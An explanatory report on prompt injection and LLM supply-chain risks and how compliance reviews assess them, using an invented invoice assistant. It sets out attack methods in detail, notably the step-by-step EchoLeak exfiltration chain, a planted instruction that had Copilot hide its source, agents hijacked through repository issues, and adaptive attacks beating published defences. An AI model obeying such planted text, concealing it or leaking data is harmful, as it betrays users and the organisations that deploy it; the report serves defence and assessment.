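# Prompt injection and software supply-chain risks in LLM-based applications, and how compliance reviews assess them

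## What goes into an LLM-based application, and what is a compliance review?

Prompt injection and software supply-chain compromise are two ways of attacking products built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and AI assistants, which generate text in response to text. In a prompt injection, someone places text where the model will read it, causing the model to depart from its developer's or user's instructions. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with something the product's maker obtained from elsewhere, such as a code library, a model or connecting software. A compliance review checks a product or its maker against a stated set of requirements. Companies that buy LLM products and regulators that oversee them use these reviews to judge whether the maker has such risks under control. The best-known review schemes are older than LLM products and were designed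 for software whose developers could specify in advance what it would do with a given input.

### The parts of an LLM-based application

An LLM-based application consists of a model and the code, data and tools around it. The model only continues a sequence of text. That sequence, the context window, holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, any documents the application has looked up and the results of earlier actions. When the model's output names a tool and its inputs, ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. An application that chooses and carries out actions this way over several steps is called an agent.

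Take an invented product, an invoice assistant that a small software vendor sells to mid-sized companies. It reads the emails that suppliers send to a customer's accounts department, compares each invoice with the contract and drafts a payment for a clerk to approve. The vendor wrote the code that ties the product together, but five pieces come from other people:

- The language model runs on a model provider's servers, and the vendor pays for access.
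- An open-source gateway library passes requests to the provider and holds the access keys. It brings in further libraries of its own.
- An embedding model, which the vendor downloaded from a public repository, turns a passage of text into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the product can search contracts by meaning.
- Two connectors, programs that give the model access to outside services, link the assistant to the customer's mailbox and to its accounting system.

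Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €18,400, and a clerk types "Process today's invoices".

1. The mailbox connector fetches the email and the attached PDF. Outside text enters here, and anyone who knows the address can write it.
2. The embedding model converts the invoice into numbers, and the search returns the closest passages from the customer's contracts. Suppliers' lawyers drafted some of those passages, so this is outside text as well.
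3. The vendor's code assembles the context window from the system prompt, the clerk's request, the email, the contract passages and a description of each available tool. The connectors' makers wrote the tool descriptions, which means that a connector brings in text as well as software.
4. The gateway library sends everything to the provider. The model's reply asks for the supplier's bank details, the accounting connector looks them up, and the code adds them to the context window.
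5. On the next pass the model produces a draft payment with an amount, an account number and a reason. The accounting connector files the draft, and the clerk approves or rejects it.

The clerk typed only three words of this input, and strangers may have written most of the rest. The model receives all of it as one run of text, which makes prompt injection possible. As ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* explains, instructions and information both consist of words, and there is no reliable way to mark part of the text so that the model won't follow instructions in it.

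An attacker can also get in through the outside software. Every context window passes through the gateway library, so an attacker who corrupts it can copy the invoices and access keys without fooling the model. The connectors hold credentials for the mailbox and the accounts. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities*, treats any organisation as exposed if it uses third-party LLM services, builds LLMs into products or enables plugins and connectors. By that definition, the vendor and its customer are both exposed, although only the vendor chose the library.

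### Who reviews such a product, and on what evidence

Before the customer lets the assistant into its accounting system, its security staff will want some assurance. They may meet five kinds of review.

| Review | Who carries it out | What counts as evidence | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer security questionnaire | The customer's security or purchasing staff | The vendor's written answers, with policies and test summaries attached | That customer |
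| SOC 2 attestation | An independent accounting firm | Documents, system settings, interviews and samples of past records | Customers and their auditors, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO certification, commonly to ISO/IEC 27001 for information security | A certification body | Risk assessments, internal audit records, interviews and sampled controls | Anyone who accepts the certificate |
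| AI-specific certification, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management | A certification body or the scheme's approved assessors | Similar records about AI, including impact assessments; in some schemes, technical tests | Buyers who want assurance about AI in particular |
| Legal conformity assessment | The maker itself or, for some products, an independent body that the state has designated | A technical file with a risk assessment, design documents and test reports | Regulators, and buyers in the markets where the law applies |

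A questionnaire is the most flexible of these, because the customer can ask directly whether a hostile email could change a payment. It is also the easiest to answer badly, since nobody verifies the answers unless the customer does. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to reduce a named risk. The vendor describes these controls itself, and if its description leaves out the mailbox connector, the opinion may not cover it. An ISO certificate covers how an organisation manages security within a stated scope, and a buyer who sees only the certificate learns little about any single control.

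Unlike the others, conformity assessment is required by law before a maker may sell certain products. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, points out that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. For example, the invoice assistant's vendor may ship an accounting connector that can only draft payments, and a customer may then give it credentials that can also send them.

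### Checking that a control exists and testing what the product does

These reviews use evidence that a control exists and evidence of how the system behaves, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the vendor states that a person approves every payment. To check that this control exists, an auditor reads the policy, looks at the setting that enforces it and checks forty past payments for an approver's name. To test behaviour, someone sends a copy of the assistant a few hundred hostile invoices and counts how many produce a draft with the wrong bank account.

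Either result can be good while the other is bad. All forty payments may carry an approver's name even though the clerk approved each in two seconds without looking at the account number. Or the assistant may resist every hostile invoice in the test while the approval setting has been off since March. Most of the evidence in an ordinary SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit consists of records and settings, which suit controls that work the same way each time. A model may respond differently to the same email if it receives it twice, so passing a single test proves little about its behaviour.

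A behavioural test can also cover the wrong part of the system. NVISO's *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (2026), an article from a security consultancy, divides a running AI system into three checkpoints: input, processing and output. Most teams put their checks on input and output, but indirect attacks enter during processing, through retrieved documents, tool state or session context rather than the user's prompt. A vendor could type a thousand attacks into the clerk's chat box, block them all and report the result truthfully, and its customer would still not know what happens when the attack is in a supplier's PDF. A reviewer therefore needs to know where the testers placed the attack text in order to interpret the pass rate.

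### The OWASP list and its incident data

To decide which risks to ask about, reviewers often start from the Top 10 for LLM Applications. It is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that offers free security guidance. The list is a guide to priorities, and nobody can be certified against it. The 2026 edition came out in early August. The last column of the table below applies each risk to the invoice assistant.

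| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it could mean for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text in a supplier's email changes what the model does |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Prices or bank details reach someone who should not see them |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The accounting connector can send payments when drafting would do |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A new release of the gateway library contains an attacker's code |
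| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone has trained hidden behaviour into the embedding model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A flood of long attachments runs up the bill for the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The model misreads a total, with no attacker involved |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | 7 | An outsider learns the approval rules from the system prompt |
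| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The contract search returns another customer's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Code passes the model's output to the accounts unchecked |

For this edition, the project checked its contributors' votes against recorded incidents for the first time. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the method by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents and had enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and, according to Cyber Security News, from collections of reported AI harms. The votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. OWASP's announcement (2026) describes the exercise as a test of community expertise against real events.

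The practitioner vote and the incident counts differed most awkwardly on prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports from the OWASP document. OWASP says the public count understates the risk because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The project's name for this is the "defense effect", according to Invicti, which calls it the main reason that injection kept first place.

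The 75/25 split does not obviously produce that result. Injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly on both measures. If it came second on both, its average would be 2, which would put it ahead of injection. Either the voters preferred injection by a margin that ranks don't show, or the project leads allowed for the defence effect when they settled the order.

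It is also possible that practitioners overrate injection. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from Mend.io, another security vendor, offers some support for this, though it discusses a different risk. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top by incident count. Mend.io's explanation is that people who do security work focus on attackers, and so underrate failures in which the model was simply wrong and something downstream relied on its output. The same habit could lead them to overrate an attack they discuss every day. Some practitioners also have a commercial interest in the subject. Constantin notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam.

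The defence effect is also hard to disprove. A high count of injections would have justified ranking injection first, and OWASP takes a low count as a sign that defences are working. A low count could equally mean that few attackers try injection or that few victims report it. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in named software, so an injection against one company's private assistant may never appear in one. An analyst might also reasonably classify a diverted payment as excessive agency, even if a hostile email started it. The incident data cannot settle which explanation is right, but they do show that the first-place ranking is not proof that injection causes the most recorded harm.

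The dispute matters less for a particular product, because its exposure depends on its own design rather than on the average across thousands of other products. The invoice assistant is exposed because it reads mail from strangers and drafts payments. Whichever side is right, OWASP's advice still applies. It recommends assuming that hostile text will sometimes get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and where its output may go.

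Supply chain fell from third place to fourth. ReversingLabs, a software security company, attributes the drop to excessive agency rising to third, which pushed supply chain and poisoning down one place each, so the drop probably does not mean that supply chain risk has decreased. OWASP defines the category broadly. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, an LLM supply chain includes third-party models, training data, model files and adapters (small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour) as well as conventional software dependencies. For the invoice assistant, an inventory of code libraries would leave out both the hosted model and the downloaded embedding model.

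Prompt injection and supply-chain risks call for checks at different times. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, the Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026) sorted the ten entries by where a defender can act. Six of them, including prompt injection, arise during a single request, where limiting permissions and checking output help. Supply-chain and poisoning risks arise over the product's life cycle. Someone can swap a model or package when the vendor downloads, builds or updates it, and the damage persists across requests. Checking permissions on each request therefore cannot replace checking where models and packages came from.

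OWASP's list also has limits for compliance reviewers. It covers the model as a component inside an application. OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 for models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions, and an assistant that files draft payments should be reviewed against both lists. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The nine don't include the SOC 2 criteria or any ISO standard, so an auditor who uses only the Top 10 will have to work out which SOC 2 or ISO control, if any, covers prompt injection. OWASP offers a separate crosswalk to established security and compliance frameworks.

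## How does prompt injection work, and why is there no complete fix?

Software splits the text in a language model's context window into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives the model their ID numbers as one sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and where a user's message or a tool result begins, and training makes models more likely to follow instructions in some of these parts than in others. But these markers only influence the model's predictions, and no separate mechanism checks whether an instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

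OpenAI researchers proposed a stronger version of this training in April 2024. It teaches a model to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above text from third parties. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that this ranking is only a preference and does not strictly separate one kind of text from another.

An assistant can't tell from a message's wording whether to act on it, either. Suppose an email says that a supplier has changed banks and asks for future payments to go to a new account. An honest supplier and a fraudster could send the same words. Whether the assistant should act on them depends on who sent them and what that person has the right to change, and the words don't contain that information. The assistant also can't ignore every request in an email, because the customer bought it to deal with suppliers' requests.

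### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security researchers have known about the weakness since 2022. According to Rijo, the company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI that May under the name "command injection". In September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that one added line could subvert a translation prompt, and the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack on websites.

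SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by customer name, and carelessly written code pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a query. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command, which the database will run. A parameterised query prevents this. The code sends the database a query with a blank where the name belongs and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command.

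In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that comparing the two is dangerous. He starts with a case where they look alike. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. As in SQL injection, the system treats data as an instruction. But a database handles commands and values differently, and parameterised queries rely on that difference. A model only predicts the next token, whatever the earlier tokens were for, so a fix for prompt injection has no such difference to rely on.

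David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can induce to act on their behalf. The blogger astral100 gives the example of a web browser that a malicious site tricks into sending requests to the user's bank. Banks can block that attack by requiring each request to include a secret value that the malicious site can't know. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because he sees no equivalent measure that would remove the risk.

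This matters for a compliance review because a reviewer who has SQL injection in mind will ask whether the vendor has applied the fix. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. In his view, organisations can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but they have to manage the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls and that someone must accept. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for an LLM. It is therefore more useful to ask the invoice assistant's vendor who accepted the residual risk and what they thought it was.

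*Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), still puts prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code. The survey names the category after both instruction injection and confused deputies. This grouping reasonably describes how the attacks begin, since in each of them untrusted text ends up controlling a system, but it is a poor guide to what a developer can do about them.

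David C's argument is about how current models work, and he says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He doesn't prove that no model could keep instructions and data apart. Still, companies that build these systems don't describe a fix as close. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's generative AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this isn't a technical problem you "solve" before moving on. Even SQL injection, which has a fix, was slow to decline. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches.

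### How injection differs from jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. The examples of prompt injection in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) include a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak that used role play to get past content filters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates the terms. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety policies, for example by producing dangerous instructions. Prompt injection means getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. An attacker may use prompt injection to jailbreak a model, but also to steal data or misuse a tool.

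Jailbreaks and prompt injections also usually differ in who the victim is. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its maker's rules. In an injection through a supplier's invoice, the user is the victim, and the output may not break any content rule, since a draft payment with the wrong account number looks as harmless as one with the right number. So if a vendor offers evidence that its model provider tests for dangerous content, the reviewer learns very little about whether a supplier can redirect a payment.

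### The variants

Injections differ in where the attacker places the text and how long it stays there.

| Variant | How the text reaches the model | Example with the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The attacker types it | A clerk asks the assistant to reveal its approval rules |
| Indirect | It arrives in content that the application fetches | A supplier adds a hidden line to a PDF |
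| In an image or a recording | The model reads a picture, or hears or reads a transcript of speech | A scanned invoice carries faint text in its background |
| Stored in memory | The application saves it and loads it again in later sessions | A false note about a supplier affects every later invoice |

Kai Greshake and five co-authors described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. As Rijo recounts, they showed that attackers could compromise an application without interacting with it directly, by planting instructions in content it retrieves. To attack the invoice assistant, an outsider needs only its email address.

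Hiding the text from people is easy. Rijo lists white text on a white background, comments in a web page's code, image descriptions, off-screen elements and zero-width characters. A clerk who opens the PDF and sees nothing odd cannot assume it is clean, because the software that extracts the text may pass on words the clerk cannot see.

Images can carry an attack even when the application never extracts text from the page. The security team at the browser maker Brave showed that instructions rendered into a screenshot could reach an agent that worked from the image alone. When researchers changed only a product's image in StakeBench, a benchmark for web agents published in June 2026, the agent's selection rate for that product rose from 10% to 76.67%. Sound opens a similar route in applications that accept voice messages or transcribe calls, because the speaker's words enter the context window.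 A vendor that scans only the text of incoming messages has not covered either route.

An injection can persist in an assistant's memory. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on each supplier, and a hostile email in March leads it to record that one supplier's invoices need no contract check. When the clerk processes a clean invoice in June, the false note enters the context window from the assistant's own storage. By then the vendor may have deleted the email, and the note looks like the assistant's own conclusion. A tester who starts every trial with an empty memory would miss this.

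### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented example of an indirect injection in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research group at the security company Aim Security, built the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account. Outsiders couldn't use Copilot, so the attack had to start with an email.

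1. The attacker sends an employee a plain text email with no malware in it. This requires only that the company accept mail from strangers and let Copilot read it.
2. Microsoft has a classifier that looks for injections before text reaches the model. The email gets past it by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The step depends on the classifier being unable to tell such instructions from normal business mail.
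3. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot searches for relevant material. To make sure that the search returned the email, Aim Labs wrote a long message with sections on common topics, such as staff leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each. This works because Copilot searches outside mail together with internal files.
4. The model now has the email and the company's data in one context window. The email asks for the most sensitive information there, and the model picks it out. The condition here is that an outsider's instructions can apply to data that the outsider has no right to see, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation".
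5. Copilot can't send email itself, so the attacker needs another way out. The model writes a link to an image on the attacker's server and puts the secret in the link's address. Copilot removes outside links written in the usual notation, but its filter doesn't recognise an alternative notation that gives the address further down the text. The step depends on that gap.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears, without a click. A browser rule allows images only from approved domains. One of those domains belongs to Microsoft Teams and hosts a service that fetches any address it receives, so the attacker routes the request through it. The secret arrives in the attacker's server log. This last step needs an approved service that will contact unapproved ones.

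The email also told its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its cited sources. Reddy and Gujral point out that an employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image.

"Zero-click" here means the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything in it. They did have to use Copilot for something, but people who have Copilot do that anyway.

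Steps 2 to 4 exploited the model's inability to separate instructions from data, while steps 5 and 6 exploited ordinary software mistakes. Correcting either mistake would have closed this route. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Ravia makes the larger claim that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could weaponise. He argues that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to point a chatbot at a malicious page or tightly limited what could leak. Aim Security sold protection against this kind of attack, and the article recommends that protection, so the claim to be first deserves some caution, though the technical steps don't depend on it.

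The trifecta is a good test for data theft, but it doesn't cover every risk to the invoice assistant. An attacker could change the account number on a draft payment without sending any data out.

An auditor who checked only that Microsoft's controls existed would have found an injection classifier, a link filter and a rule on image sources. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, so a customer that reviewed only its own configuration would have found nothing to correct. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

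That catalogue entry, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text passed to another component. The description fits SQL injection, where the attack depends on certain punctuation. The EchoLeak email consisted of ordinary sentences, so its instructions contained no special element to neutralise. A reviewer who relied on the classification would look for the wrong control.

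EchoLeak was a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit because it worked against a product in use, but they also report that Microsoft found no evidence of attackers using it. In the catalogue entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". CISA recorded that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after publication, so the assessment can't rule out later attempts against similar products.

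### What changes when the model can act

Copilot could only write an answer, so Aim Labs had to use an image link to get data out. An agent with tools may give an attacker a much more direct way to do harm. David C suggests assessing an injection's impact by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. For the invoice assistant, that means asking what a stranger could do with the accounting connector.

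A case from July 2026 involved Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden instructions there can cause AI coding agents to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions. This is serious because someone who can only add text to a project may be able to reach whatever the developer can reach. If the agent works under the developer's account, the access log will show an authorised person opening files they are allowed to open, and an auditor who sampled the log would see nothing wrong.

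Another case involved a real attack rather than a researcher's demonstration. According to the blogger astral100, on 28 January 2026 someone opened an issue on the public code repository of Cline, an AI coding assistant. An issue is a bug report or request, and on most public repositories anyone with an account can file one. The blogger describes the outcome as one bot installing another. The attacker needed no access to Cline's systems beyond the ability to submit text that an automated assistant would read. The case is also partly a supply-chain problem, because an injection against a software maker can threaten everyone who installs its software.

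Giving an assistant more powers also attracts attacks that don't use hostile text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the security firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and act on web pages. The extension waited for a user's click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click was real. Another installed extension could fake the click with six lines of code and have the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. The attacker forges a click and supplies no instructions, so this isn't strictly prompt injection. It resembles the other cases because the assistant used a person's access on behalf of someone else, and a reviewer who tested only hostile documents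 would have missed it.

### Evidence of criminal use

Attempts at prompt injection are much better documented than any harm they have caused. In April 2026, Google's threat intelligence staff published a study of injections on the public web. According to SecurityWeek, they searched Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, for known patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. There were a great many false positives, because much of the matching text came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Counts based on pattern matching alone are therefore likely to be far too high.

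The remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, attempts to influence search rankings, helpful guidance for agents, and some malicious instructions. A few were meant to extract data, including one instruction to email the contents of a computer's password file and the folder that normally holds its login keys. But the researchers "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. They took this to mean that attackers had not yet used published research on a large scale.

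That finding carries some weight because Google sells security products and could gain from a more alarming result. But it also sells AI agents, and customers may be readier to buy them if they think attacks are rare. The larger limitation is that Google searched a web archive, which contains no private email, supplier invoices or internal code projects, and left out social media. An email like EchoLeak's would never have appeared in the archive, and might not have matched a known pattern if it had. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of how often attackers target tools that read mail, such as the invoice assistant.

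By August, Underhill (2026) had reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This makes Google's spring finding a weak basis for assuming that advanced attacks will stay rare, though it doesn't establish how many attacks succeeded or how much anyone lost.

Neither the web search nor the report on criminal tools measured losses, so neither can show that losses are small. Victims may also have trouble noticing them. An employee hit by an attack like EchoLeak might remember at most a broken image. In one kind of failure that StakeBench describes, according to Rijo, the shopper still gets an acceptable recommendation while a competing seller loses the sale. Neither the shopper nor the seller would have a reason to report an incident. If a vendor says it has never had a prompt injection incident,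 the reviewer should ask what the vendor records and whether those records would reveal one.

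## How is resistance to prompt injection tested, and what does a test result show?

To test resistance to prompt injection, testers attack a copy of the product and count how often they succeed, because a lack of recorded incidents is little evidence that the product is resistant. A success rate such as 2% depends on the product as well as on how the testers attacked, how many times they tried and which safeguards were switched on.

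### One test from start to finish

A single test case for the invoice assistant could run as follows.

1. The tester picks an ordinary task: a clerk asks the assistant to process an invoice from a known supplier, whose contract and bank details are already in the test system.
2. The tester fixes the attacker's goal, which here is a draft payment to an account number that the attacker chose.
3. The tester writes text meant to achieve that goal and plants it where a real attacker could, such as in the PDF attached to the supplier's email. The clerk's request stays the same.
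4. The assistant processes the invoice with its usual connectors, which the tester has linked to a dummy mailbox and dummy accounts.
5. A script compares the account number on the draft with the attacker's. If they match, the attack succeeded.
6. The tester repeats the task without the planted text and checks that the assistant drafts the correct payment.

Without the last step, an assistant that refused every invoice would get a perfect score. A filter that screens text for injections can also score well by blocking too much. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many successful attacks looked like ordinary business instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot more harmless text.

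Judging success is easy in this example because the account number either matches or doesn't. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) used a similarly strict criterion in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, told the model to protect it, and counted an attack as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply. Other goals, such as slanting a summary, have no exact answer to match, so testers often ask a second language model to judge the output. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can themselves be manipulated, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

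Testers also define a successful attack differently. In an indirect injection competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model makers, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Suppose the invoice assistant drafts a payment to the wrong account but tells the clerk that it changed the number because of an email. The script in step 5 would count this as a successful attack, but it would fail under Gray Swan's rule because the clerk has a chance to notice. Either rule is defensible, but a reviewer has to know which one the testers used to produce the figure.

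### What an attack success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If 6 of 300 hostile invoices produce a draft with the wrong account number, the rate is 2%.

This ratio is commonly reported either per attempt or per scenario, where a scenario counts as a success if at least one attempt gets through. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds in 20 of the 1,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is 2%. If the 20 successes fell in 20 different scenarios, the rate per scenario is 20%. If they all fell in two scenarios, it is only 2%. A vendor could truthfully report 2% in both cases, although the first product was vulnerable in ten times as many scenarios.

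The product's configuration can change the result even more. The technology site VentureBeat reported rates for several settings from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Opus models.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, extended thinking on | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
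| The same | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 operating a web browser, thinking on | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Attack success rates of 0% and 78.6% are both accurate for Opus 4.6, so a vendor whose product uses the model could quote the first and a competitor could quote the second. Results differ between coding and graphical-interface tests, which is a reason to ask whether a test used the kind of input that the product receives. For example, a result from tests on source code is weak evidence about a product that reads scanned invoices.

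A test result also depends on the attacks used. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 results for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors and used attacks that the company already knew. The language of an attack can also determine whether it works. Serpa and colleagues got 300 models to reveal the code, 170 of them in exchanges that switched out of English, most often into French. A tester who wrote attacks only in English might have recorded many of those 170 models as safe.

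### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone using a supplier's mailbox can easily send 100 emails, so a 1% success rate gives little protection if nobody notices the failed attempts.

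Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, against strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark. The middle column below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each, the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios. A reviewer should therefore prefer results measured at several attempt counts to estimates calculated from a single rate.

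Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and any higher rate would make it less likely. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. When every attack fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so 30 failed attacks leave room for a success rate of nearly 10%. A vendor's report of "no successful attacks" therefore shows very little unless it includes the number of trials.

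Those 300 trials also have to differ from each other. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the security journalist Zorz (2026) reported research suggesting that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission.) In that research, training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one trial than to 300, so the upper bound could be far above 1%.

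Neither calculation holds if the attacker adapts. The 63% figure holds only if *p* stays at 1%, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it with every attempt, and an attack that has worked once may keep working. The 1% upper bound holds only if future attacks resemble a random sample of the tested ones, and an attacker has every reason to look for something the testers didn't try. Running more trials of the same kind tightens the bound but doesn't make future attacks any more likely to resemble the tested ones.

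### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how large this difference can be for 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic search program not adapted to the defence.

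The team instead designed attacks for each defence. In each round, their automated attacks proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the promising ones and revised the method for the next round. One version used a language model to rewrite candidates. Another trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

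For most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. These are the results of the search-based attack on defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
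| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those figures came from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that was once a standard test for agents. A low attack success rate on its original attacks now shows mainly that a defence can stop attacks that people have had two years to study.

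On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Success by any one of several hundred people was enough, so the human result shows that a working attack existed in every scenario, but not how often an ordinary criminal would find it.

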